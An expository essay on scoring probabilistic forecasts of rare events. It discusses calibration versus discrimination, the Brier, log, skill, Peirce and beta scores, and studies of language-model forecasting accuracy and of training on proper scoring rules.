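*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. For a quantity such as temperature, sharp forecasts give narrow ranges, and for a yes-or-no event they give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Anyone can make sharp forecasts by being overconfident, so the principle requires calibration first.

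They tested the idea in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. For each one, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ. A "climatological" forecaster, equivalent to a base-rate forecaster, knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2.

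| | Ideal | Climatological |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 90% range | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of the 90% range | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 1.41 | 1.75 |

Both forecasters passed the standard calibration check, but the ideal forecaster gave much narrower ranges. The log score, which reflects both calibration and sharpness, correctly ranked the ideal forecaster higher. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend routinely checking sharpness as well as calibration, and using proper scores to rank forecasters.

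The principle was at first a conjecture, which Tsyplakov later proved, but only for forecasts that are perfectly calibrated in a strict sense, according to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020). Pohle extends it to imperfect forecasters, who should maximise resolution and minimise miscalibration together, and may have to trade one against the other. In a survey of professional forecasters in the United States, Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in forecasts of inflation and economic growth. But the forecasts for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current one because they had far less resolution, a difference that a check of calibration alone would have missed.

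Resolution is also a better guide than sharpness for rare events, because a forecaster who gives every safety question a 2% probability looks sharp but has no resolution on those questions.

### Misreadings of the Brier score

Hoessly attributes much of the trouble with the Brier score to five misconceptions. One is that a perfect model would score 0. A model can score 0 only if every forecast is either 0% or 100% and every one is right. Most medical outcomes are uncertain, so a score of 0 more likely indicates a mistake in the analysis.

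A low Brier score does not necessarily mean good calibration. Hoessly fitted a model to American health survey data in which 7% of people had osteoporosis, treated the model's probabilities as the true ones, and simulated who would have the disease. Forecasting the true probabilities gave a median Brier score of 0.054. Adding 10 percentage points to every forecast raised the median only to 0.064, even though the average forecast was then more than twice the base rate.

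Hoessly's warning against comparing different populations applies even to perfect forecasts. In a similar simulation for smoking, with a base rate of 26%, the true probabilities scored 0.168. The inflated osteoporosis forecasts scored far better, although the smoking forecasts could not be improved. Equal base rates do not guarantee a fair comparison either. Hoessly simulated two populations with a base rate of 50%. In one, the true risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179. In the other, the risks lay closer to 50%, and perfect forecasts scored worse, at 0.200.

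Finally, a reasonable model can score near b(1−b) or even worse, though some readers assume that only a useless one would. For osteoporosis, b(1−b) is about 0.065, and even the true probabilities improve on it by only 0.011. Chance can hide an improvement this small. When Hoessly simulated 300 patients with true risks spread evenly between 0% and 20%, forecasts equal to the true risks scored worse than b(1−b) about 6% of the time.

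Hoessly concludes that the Brier score is a reliable way to compare forecasts of the same events. Using the same events resolves the complaint about different populations, but does not help if the shared set mixes common and rare questions.

### Testing the skill score

Meteorologists introduced skill scores to compare forecasts for places and seasons that differ in how predictable they are. Gneiting and Raftery give the general formula:

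skill score = (forecaster's score − reference score) / (best possible score − reference score)

The best possible Brier score is 0, so the formula becomes 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score). Kattan and Gerds recommend this version, which they call the "index of prediction accuracy". A score of 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than predicting the base rate, and a negative score means the model is harmful.

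Applied to Hoessly's simulations, the skill score corrects the comparison between diseases and habits, giving the inflated osteoporosis forecasts about 2% and the perfect smoking forecasts 13%. But it does not correct the comparison between the two populations with a base rate of 50%, where the forecasts with errors get 28% and the perfect ones 20%. Both populations have the same reference score, 0.25, because the skill score adjusts for the base rate but not for how much the true risks vary.

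These examples also show that perfect probabilities may score far below 100%. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, criticises skill scores because a low score suggests room for improvement that may not exist. Skill scores are also biased in small samples. In one example, which uses squared errors in forecasts of a quantity, two forecasters are equally good, so their relative skill should be zero, but its expected value is −25% with 10 forecasts and −2% with 100. Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the two scores, which does not have this bias.

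Skill scores are also generally improper. Suppose the reference forecast is 10% and a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance. If the event does not happen, the reference has a Brier score of only 0.01, so even a low forecast can look bad in comparison. The forecaster would get the best expected skill score on this one question by reporting about 0.3%. Gneiting and Raftery note that, for the Brier skill score, the benefit of such dishonesty becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Evaluators should therefore calculate a skill score from average scores over many questions rather than averaging the skill scores of single questions.

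To see how the skill score works on a mixed set, suppose an evaluator pools equal numbers of Hoessly's osteoporosis and smoking cases. The smoking forecasts always equal the true probabilities, while the osteoporosis forecasts vary.

| Osteoporosis forecasts | Skill on osteoporosis | Skill on smoking | Skill on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 17% | 13% | 20% |
| True probabilities plus 10 points | 2% | 13% | 16% |
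| Base rate for everyone | 0% | 13% | 16% |

The separate scores show a problem with the osteoporosis forecasts in the last two rows. The pooled score drops by only four points and stays above the score for either condition, since it again includes credit for knowing the kind of question. Kattan and Gerds warn that their index may not reflect improvements for a small part of the population.

Even the separate skill scores of 2% and 0% don't show that the inflated forecasts are easy to correct. These forecasts still rank the patients as well as possible, and subtracting 10 points from each would make them perfect, whereas no such adjustment would help a forecaster who gives everyone the base rate. The difference would show up in a calibration plot, where the inflated forecasts would fall well below the diagonal, or in the reliability and resolution terms for osteoporosis alone.

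## The case for putting discrimination first

Supporters of putting discrimination first argue that a simple adjustment can fix poor calibration but not poor discrimination, because telling cases apart requires knowledge that the adjustment cannot supply. They say that even someone who knows nothing about the events can make calibrated forecasts, and that anyone with a record of past outcomes can calibrate forecasts later.

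*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% for wet days and 0% for dry days. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over any even number of days, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25.

Foster and Hart divide forecasting into two tasks. A forecaster sorts days into groups that get the same forecast, then labels each group with a probability. Calibration depends only on whether the labels are right. They measure the sorting with the refinement score, the average variance of the outcomes within each group, where lower is better. This score equals the uncertainty term minus the resolution term, and adding the reliability term to it gives the Brier score.

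Suppose a third forecaster says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry day. Each forecast is off by 25 points, which gives a reliability term of 0.0625, but the forecasts separate wet days from dry days perfectly, so the refinement term is zero. The Brier score is therefore 0.0625, a quarter of the score of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

### Calibration without knowledge

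The uninformative forecaster in the rain example knew how often it rained. *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), by Foster and Vohra, proves that calibration does not require even this knowledge. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather.

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses this game. An opponent who knows the rule can make it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more and wet whenever it is lower, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. But if the forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random, the opponent can no longer predict it exactly. Foster and Vohra prove that a suitable random method brings the stated probabilities as close as one likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the weather.

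*Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the opponent's strategy. The forecaster must choose from a limited list of probabilities, such as multiples of 10%, and the game lasts a fixed number of days. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could be calibrated by announcing each day's true chance of rain, rounded to the nearest value on the list. Since every strategy has a good reply, and the game is finite with one side's gain being the other's loss, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that a single random strategy does as well against all opponents. The proof also shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, so an error of 0.1 takes at most 1,000 days and an error of 0.01 at most a million.

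A forecaster can look calibrated on rare events without any special method. If an event has a base rate of 0.1%, a forecaster who always predicts 0% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.001.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) calls someone who uses Foster and Vohra's method a "charlatan", and reports that later researchers extended the result to a broader class of similar tests. Comparing forecasters with each other works better. One such test, cross-calibration, looks only at days when the forecasters gave a particular combination of forecasts. On the days when Foster and Hart's first forecaster says 100% and the second says 50%, it always rains, so the second forecaster fails. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test in the long run, and a charlatan compared with such an expert can pass only in exceptional cases. The paper proposes a test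 based on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one expert gave to the observed outcomes divided by the probability the other gave. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between their total log scores.

Real experts can also exploit a calibration test. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who has a stake in the decisions other people base on her forecasts. She can pass the test by telling the truth or by merging groups of truthful forecasts and reporting each group's average. Suppose a company's safety team knows that ten of its 100 systems each have a 20% chance of an accident and that the rest have none. If the team reports 2% for all 100, its forecasts are still calibrated, but an inspector who checks only systems with a reported risk above 10% would check none of them.

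### Adding calibration afterwards

Because calibration is such weak evidence of expertise, Foster and Hart ask whether a real expert can become calibrated without losing expertise. This is easy once the outcomes are known, because recalibration reduces the reliability term to zero without changing the groups, so the refinement score stays the same.

"Calibeating" achieves the same improvement without hindsight. Each day, its method replaces the expert's forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert gave that same forecast. For the forecaster who says 75% and 25%, there are no earlier matching forecasts on the first two days. By the third day, the only earlier forecast of 75% was followed by rain, so the method changes 75% to 100%. From the fourth day it also changes 25% to 0%, and the corrected forecasts are perfect from then on. For the forecaster who always says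 50%, the method gives the frequency of rain so far, which soon settles near 50%. It cannot use the fact that wet and dry days alternate, because the original forecast is the same every day.

Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this rule lowers the Brier score by at least the reliability term, even if an opponent chooses the weather to defeat it. The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated, but a second, randomized procedure also guarantees calibration. Foster and Hart also extend the method to several forecasters and to the log score. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes the goal as improving reliability without sacrificing skill.

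For rare events, however, the correction is harder than it sounds, because it has to be estimated from outcomes. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 2% to each of 100 independent safety questions. There is a 13% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the method would lower the next forecast of 2% to 0%. That would make a correct forecast worse, and if the next event happened, the log score would be infinite.

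Foster and Hart's conclusion is also narrower than the slogan "discrimination first". They recommend testing experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone, and they add that calibration is still useful. Their argument shows that sorting matters more than labelling, but common questions still dominate an average Brier score.

### The conclave example

Paleka and colleagues apply the argument to a set of only rare events, using an example based on a 2023 post by Eigil Rischel. One hundred cardinals are about to elect a pope, and each question in the set is whether a particular cardinal will be chosen. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the front-runners wins.

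| | 1% for everyone | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The first forecaster's only bin contains one success in 100, exactly as forecast, so the ECE is 0. In the second forecaster's 10% bin, one of the five cardinals wins, a gap of 10 percentage points. Nobody in the other bin wins, a gap of 0.5 percentage points. The second forecaster's ECE is therefore 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.0098. The second forecaster's Brier score is (0.81 + 4 × 0.01 + 95 × 0.000025) / 100 = 0.0085, where 0.81 comes from the winner. Someone choosing by ECE would pick the first forecaster, who knows nothing about the candidates.

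Much of the second forecaster's calibration error comes from scoring only one conclave. Five forecasts of 10% imply a 50% chance that one of the five wins. In a single conclave, one of them wins or none does, so the observed frequency is 20% or 0%, which is 10 points from the forecast either way. If front-runners won half of a long series of conclaves, the frequency in that bin would approach 10% and the ECE would nearly vanish. The forecaster who gives everyone 1% has an ECE of zero from the first conclave onwards. On a small set of rare events, forecasters who do not try to tell cases apart therefore tend to get a lower ECE than those who do.

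Paleka and colleagues also chose an outcome that favours the second forecaster. If an outsider had won, the second forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.0104, worse than the first forecaster's. The second forecaster does better on average if a front-runner wins more than about 28% of the time. At the 50% implied by the forecasts, its average score would be 0.0095, so its average advantage is much smaller than its advantage when a front-runner wins.

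### Peirce's skill score

For forecasts that simply say yes or no, there are no probabilities to calibrate, and the whole question is how well the forecaster separates events from non-events. C. S. Peirce's answer to Finley's tornado forecasts was to subtract the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, the share of real events that the forecaster flagged:

Peirce skill score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

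Finley gets 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52. Always saying "no tornado" scores 0 − 0 and always saying "tornado" scores 1 − 1, so both get zero. Peirce imagined that an infallible prophet made some of the forecasts and an ignorant person made the rest. The score is the prophet's share, so Finley did as well as someone who is infallible 52% of the time and otherwise guesses. For yes-or-no forecasts, the AUROC equals (1 + Peirce skill score) / 2, so the two measures contain the same information.

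Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature that meets three requirements for judging forecasts of rare and severe events.

First, a score must give credit only for success beyond chance. This requirement rules out the percentage correct but not the Heidke skill score, which compares the number of correct forecasts with the number expected by chance.

The second requirement concerns what philosophers call direction of fit. Ebert and Milne borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If list and basket differ, the shopper should change the basket, but the detective should change the list. Forecasters are like the detective, because their forecasts have to match the world. A score should therefore start from what happened and measure how much of it the forecaster identified. The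 Clayton skill score instead starts from the forecasts and subtracts the event rate after all-clears from the event rate after warnings. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, mixes both directions by combining the share of events flagged with the share of warnings that come true.

Third, a score should count a missed event as worse than a false alarm. Ebert and Milne illustrate this with two sets of forecasts that make the same number of errors.

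| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1 |
| Misses | 1 | 5 |
| Correct all-clears | 500 | 500 |
| Percentage correct | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Heidke skill score | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Clayton skill score | 0.498 | 0.823 |
| Peirce skill score | 0.823 | 0.498 |

Only Peirce's score is better for forecast A, which missed one event while B missed five. The comparison is not quite fair, since six events happened in A and ten in B. But the score also weights misses more heavily than false alarms within B alone. Turning a miss into a hit would add 1/10 to B's score, and each new false alarm would subtract only 1/501, so one extra hit would make up for 50 extra false alarms.

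This exchange rate is the number of non-events for each event. At a base rate of 0.1%, Peirce's score weights a miss 999 times as heavily as a false alarm, whether the event is a dam failure or a minor power cut. A forecaster with calibrated probabilities gets the best expected score by raising the alarm whenever the probability exceeds the base rate. The score therefore meets the third requirement only because the events are rare, and it does not depend on how much harm they do. Ebert and Milne accept that its weighting would be a drawback for severe events that are common.

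### Two studies of language models

Two studies from 2026 report calibration and discrimination separately, and they locate the models' main weakness in different places.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet money on future events. The questions covered nine areas, including politics, sport, weather and cryptocurrency. Each model gave a probability based only on the text of the question, without search results or market prices. About 1,500 of the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025, which the study treats as later than the end of the models' training data.

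On those later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a base-rate forecaster, which is a skill score of 11% to 15%. The larger of two older Qwen models scored 0.210, not significantly better than the base rate, and the smaller scored 0.234, significantly worse. Newer Claude versions did not improve on older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

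The appendix gives Murphy's decomposition for Claude Opus:

| | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

For the later questions, perfect calibration would have improved the Brier score by only 0.012, to 0.181. Most of the remaining score reflects the forecasts' failure to separate events that happened from those that didn't. Opus was better calibrated on the later events, which it knew less about, but worse at making this distinction, although the margins of error for the two periods overlap. An evaluator who looked only at calibration might have concluded that Opus was better at forecasting the unfamiliar events.

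It is unclear how much better the models could have done, because Li and colleagues did not compare them with market prices or expert forecasters. Sonnet 4.6 may also have seen some of the answers, since around 480 of the later questions resolved before the stated end of its training data in January 2026, but it scored no better than the other models. Newer Claude models have since come out, and access to current news would probably have helped all six.

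In the other study, the models could already tell cases apart fairly well, but their probabilities were badly wrong. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a particular drug makes a gene more active in a particular type of cancer cell. For each one, a model read two to 16 related experimental results and gave the probability that a further experiment would support the hypothesis. By design, half the hypotheses were true, so a base-rate forecaster would score 0.25.

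GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, well above the 0.5 of guessing. Yet neither beat the base rate on the Brier score. They scored 0.288 and 0.277, both worse than 0.25 by more than the margin of error, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

Igoe and colleagues then rescaled each probability by converting it to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), multiplying by one number and adding another. They chose the two numbers using half of the questions in each field and applied them to the other half. The table includes Ibis0, a model they had trained on similar questions using a proper scoring rule. The version shown gives a probability directly instead of writing one.

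| | Brier score before | Brier score after | Reliability before | Reliability after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0 | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

Rescaling the forecasts with two numbers per field removed nearly all the miscalibration, and both commercial models then beat the base rate comfortably. Rescaling could not improve the ranking, because it keeps forecasts in the same order. The AUROC changed slightly only because each half of the questions was adjusted separately. Ibis0 still led after all three models were rescaled the same way, because it was better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

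Calibration also carried over to new subjects more easily. When Igoe and colleagues trained the same version of Ibis0 on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability that training on all three had produced, but only −7% to 10% of the improvement in resolution.

These results support the view that calibration is the easier part, but the conditions were favourable. Rescaling requires past questions with known answers from the same field. Igoe and colleagues also suggest that calibration may have carried over because all three fields had the same base rate of 50%. In the original drug data, only about 9% of measurements showed a significant effect. Evidence that justifies a probability of 80% when half of hypotheses are true would justify only 28% in a field where 9% are true, so a model calibrated on the balanced set would be far too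 confident there. The Polymarket questions were not rare events either, since their base-rate score of 0.216 corresponds to a base rate of about 32% or 68%.

### Why ranking is not enough when events are rare

In 1885, M. H. Doolittle, another of Finley's early readers, complained that Peirce's method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled". For rare events, that proportion can be tiny even when discrimination is good. Suppose a model that screens messages for threats has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows its results for 100,000 messages.

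| Base rate | Real threats | Threats flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The Peirce skill score is 0.85 in every row, and the AUROC of these yes-or-no warnings is 0.925. Yet at a base rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of the alarms are false. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

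Ebert and Milne's second requirement suggests a defence of Peirce's score. The share of alarms that are real depends on how common threats are, which the forecaster cannot control, so it is a poor measure of skill. This defence is reasonable for comparing forecasters, but someone who receives an alarm still has to decide whether to act on it. An alarm that is real 1.8% of the time may be well worth checking, since checking such alarms finds about one threat in every 57 checks, compared with one in 1,000 for messages picked at random, but it would be a poor reason to call the police. To choose the right response, the recipient needs a probability that is correct for this base rate, which ranking does not provide.

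Another weakness of the AUROC is that it weights all parts of the ranking equally, while a reviewer with limited time can check only the top. Suppose a model ranks the 100,000 messages and places all 100 threats immediately below the top 1% of harmless messages. Each threat ranks above 99% of the harmless messages, so the AUROC is 0.99. But a reviewer who starts at the top would read 999 harmless messages before reaching the first threat.

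## The case for scores matched to the stakes

Other critics want to change the score itself. They argue that the Brier score understates errors about improbable events, and that evaluators should choose a score based on how much harm each kind of error would do.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance, for which a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%. Jewson calls the forecast of 0% "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens about once in ten trials, while the forecast of 25% is only inexact. Similarly, for an event with a chance of one in 1,000, a forecast of zero beats a forecast of one in 400. Jewson's explanation is that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between two probabilities, whereas people compare small probabilities by their ratio. He would replace it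 with the likelihood, the probability a forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Likelihood ranks forecasters in the same order as the log score.

*Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem at a true probability of 0.1%, close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. At that probability, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%. Serafini and colleagues write that overconfidence may put lives at risk when officials raise an alarm once the probability passes a threshold, and that the log score may be the right choice in such cases.

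The likelihood favours the 25% forecast only in samples where the event happens at least once, although Jewson states that it does so in every sample. There is a 35% chance that the event never happens in ten trials, in which case the 0% forecast gets a perfect score. For the event with a chance of one in 1,000, a 0% forecast has a 37% chance of keeping a perfect score through 1,000 trials.

The two scores can also disagree when neither forecast is zero. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. One forecaster says 5%, which is five times too high, and another says 0.01%, which is 100 times too low. The table shows each forecast's excess loss, which is its expected score minus the expected score of the true probability. With base-2 logarithms, the log score is measured in bits, so researchers call its excess loss "excess bits".

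| | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier score | 0.0016 | 0.0001 |
| Excess log score (bits) | 0.036 | 0.052 |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecast of 5% has about 16 times the excess Brier loss of a forecast of 0.01%, yet 5% is the better forecast by the log score. The expected total Brier scores are much closer, at 0.0115 for the 5% forecast and 0.0100 for the 0.01% forecast, because both include 0.0099 that even a perfect forecaster could not avoid.

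### How a score weights decisions

We can explain the disagreement by treating a score as an average over many people who use the forecast, each of whom has to decide whether to take a precaution. Suppose that for one of them a false alarm causes a loss of c and a miss causes a loss of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. That person's decision threshold is then c.

Now suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone receives the forecast f. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above f has failed to act and pays 1 − c. If it does not happen, everyone with a threshold below f has acted needlessly and pays c. Adding up these costs gives:

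- event happens: ∫ from f to 1 of (1 − c) dc = (1 − f)²/2
- event does not happen: ∫ from 0 to f of c dc = f²/2

Doubling these gives the Brier score. It is therefore twice the average cost over all thresholds, with every threshold weighted equally.

An inaccurate forecast harms only the people whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability p, because everyone else acts as they would if they knew p. A person in that range with threshold c loses |c − p| on average. In the example with a true probability of 1%, the forecast of 5% leads people with thresholds between 1% and 5% to take precautions that aren't worth taking. The forecast of 0.01% leads people with thresholds between 0.01% and 1% to skip precautions that are. These ranges are 4 and 0.99 percentage points wide, and the total loss grows with the square of the width, so the 5% forecast causes about 16 times as much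 loss.

The Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold at which people might act, so those who act at 1% or less get only a hundredth of the weight. If they were the only people using the forecast, saying 5% would do no harm.

This also changes how to read Jewson's example, in which the true probability is 10%. A forecast of 25% misleads people with thresholds between 10% and 25%, and a forecast of 0% misleads people with thresholds below 10%. If users' thresholds really were spread evenly, the forecast of 0% would do less harm. It is disastrous only if many users have low thresholds or those users have much more to lose.

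To get the log score, one weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) before adding up the costs. The terms 1 − c and c then cancel:

- event happens: ∫ from f to 1 of (1/c) dc = −ln f
- event does not happen: ∫ from 0 to f of 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − f)

The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. Thresholds between 0.1% and 1% therefore get about as much total weight as those between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 50%.

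Excess bits are therefore a sum of the extra costs that users bear because the forecast is not perfect:

excess bits = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (extra cost at threshold c) / (c(1 − c) ln 2) dc

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) confirms this formula numerically in a simulated betting game that compares ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging fell short of an ideal forecaster by 0.0891 bits per round, whether calculated from the betting results or from the costs at each threshold.

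Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of losses at different decision thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to work by Shuford and others in 1966. Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

### Choosing the weights

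Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, derives the weights from the decisions a person expects to face. In his example, Alice must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is 2 units worse for her than leaving it at home, and leaving it at home on a wet day is 3 units worse than carrying it. Her threshold for carrying it is therefore a 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, chance of rain. If she does not yet know which decision she will face, she should weight each threshold by the probability that she will face it multiplied by the stakes.

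On this view, the Brier score suits someone who considers all thresholds equally likely and important, while the log score suits someone who expects high stakes at probabilities near 0 or 1. Levinstein thinks the log score is roughly right for the chance that his house will burn down in the next year, because he would pay much more for insurance at 1% than at 0.01%. But he would treat chances of one in a million and one in ten million alike, whereas the log score gives ever more weight to lower thresholds.

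Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, recommend a family of scores that lets evaluators set the weights themselves. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen had introduced this "beta family" in 2005. It has two parameters, α and β:

weight at threshold c = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1)

Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If both are positive, the weight centres on α/(α + β). Increasing α and β in proportion concentrates the weight around that value, until the score depends almost entirely on one threshold. Merkle and Steyvers advise choosing the centre from the relative costs of false alarms and misses, then choosing α + β according to how certain those costs are.

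For a threshold of about 1%, one could set α = 1 and β = 99. With the weights scaled to add up to one, the excess loss in the earlier example is 0.0034 for the forecast of 5% and 0.0036 for the forecast of 0.01%. This score penalizes the two errors about equally, unlike the Brier score.

The choice of score can change the results substantially. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten members of the public who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events on a forecasting website. The person ranked third by the Brier score came last by the log score, because some of their most extreme forecasts were wrong. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, but a larger comparison also gave different results under different scores.

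In that comparison, Merkle and Steyvers tested whether the average of everyone's forecasts beat individual forecasters. Under the Brier score, it beat 519 of 624 people. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which centres the weights on about 10%, it beat only 333, or little more than half. An "event" on this website meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or a change of leader. The average did well when nothing changed but often gave too low a probability to changes that happened. Individuals predicted change more often, so they avoided some of the largest penalties.

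Merkle and Steyvers found that the choice of α + β usually made little difference when the centre was between 20% and 80%. It made more difference outside that range, where the centre for rare, high-stakes events belongs, so evaluators of such forecasts need to report both α and β. A very large α + β can also hide differences between forecasts. With α = 30 and β = 90, forecasts of 50% and 85% get practically the same score.

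The parameters are also easy to set the wrong way round. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the beta family to AI agents that state their chance of completing a task. It describes low α relative to β as a way to emphasise overconfidence, where an agent reports a high chance of success and then fails, and gives α = 2 and β = 4 as one example. With those values, however, an agent that is certain of success and fails receives a loss of 1/3, while one that is certain of failure and succeeds receives a loss of 2/3. To penalise false confidence in success more than false confidence in failure, α has to be larger than β, or the agent has to forecast its chance of failure instead.

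### Net benefit at a stated threshold

If the threshold is known, evaluators can score the decisions directly. Medical researchers often do so with net benefit, which counts hits and subtracts false alarms at the rate set by the threshold:

net benefit = hits/N − (false alarms/N) × c/(1 − c)

Here N is the number of forecasts. At a threshold of 1%, c/(1 − c) is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one hit. Net benefit also equals the base rate minus 1/(1 − c) times the average cost at threshold c, so it ranks forecasters in the same order as that average cost.

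The table applies this to Finley's tornado forecasts. It leaves out the division by N, so the unit is one correctly predicted tornado.

| How bad a miss is | Threshold | Finley | Always warn | Never warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a false alarm | 50% | −44.0 | −2,701.0 | 0 |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 27.3 | 23.2 | 0 |
| 199 times as bad | 0.5% | 27.6 | 37.2 | 0 |

Finley's forecasts were the best of the three options when a missed tornado was between 2.6 times (the break-even ratio given earlier) and about 117 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, people should always have taken precautions, whatever Finley forecast.

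Net benefit also shows large differences that the overall Brier score hid in the example with 1,000 questions. Suppose that, for the 100 safety questions, an inspector checks every system with a forecast above 1%. With the forecaster who gives all 100 systems 2%, the inspector checks them all, and the net benefit is equivalent to 1.01 hits. The forecaster who narrows the danger to ten systems gets 1.92, and the one who says 0% for every system gets 0.

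A single threshold does not suit every purpose, however. Net benefit at 1% would not change if a forecaster raised every 2% forecast to 90%, because both are above the threshold. Like the percentage correct, net benefit is proper but gives forecasters no reason to be precise, whereas a beta score with its weight spread around 1% rewards precision.

### Training a forecaster on different scores

Developers can also use scores to train models. Every strictly proper score rewards the true probabilities, so the choice among them might make no difference. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by training the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on five scores.

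Turtel and colleagues used 8,041 yes-or-no questions based on news from July 2024 to January 2026, such as whether a particular candidate would win an election. For each question, the model received summaries of articles published before the forecast date. During training, it wrote eight answers per question, each ending in a probability. Answers that scored better than the average of the eight were then made more likely, and the others less likely. The researchers kept the data, the number of training steps and all other settings the same across models, and tested the models on 965 questions held back from training.

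The log score and the Brier score differ in how sharply they distinguish between low probabilities. Suppose a model gives an event a 5% chance in one answer and a 1% chance in another, and the event happens. Under the log score, the gap between those answers is about four times the gap between forecasts of 60% and 40%. Under the Brier score, it is less than half the gap between 60% and 40%.

Besides the log and Brier scores, the experiment included the spherical score and two beta scores, written Beta(α,β). The spherical score gives most weight to thresholds near 50%. Beta(8,8) gives them even more weight, while Beta(2,8) centres its weight on 20%. The table shows the results for five answers to each test question.

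| Score used in training | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
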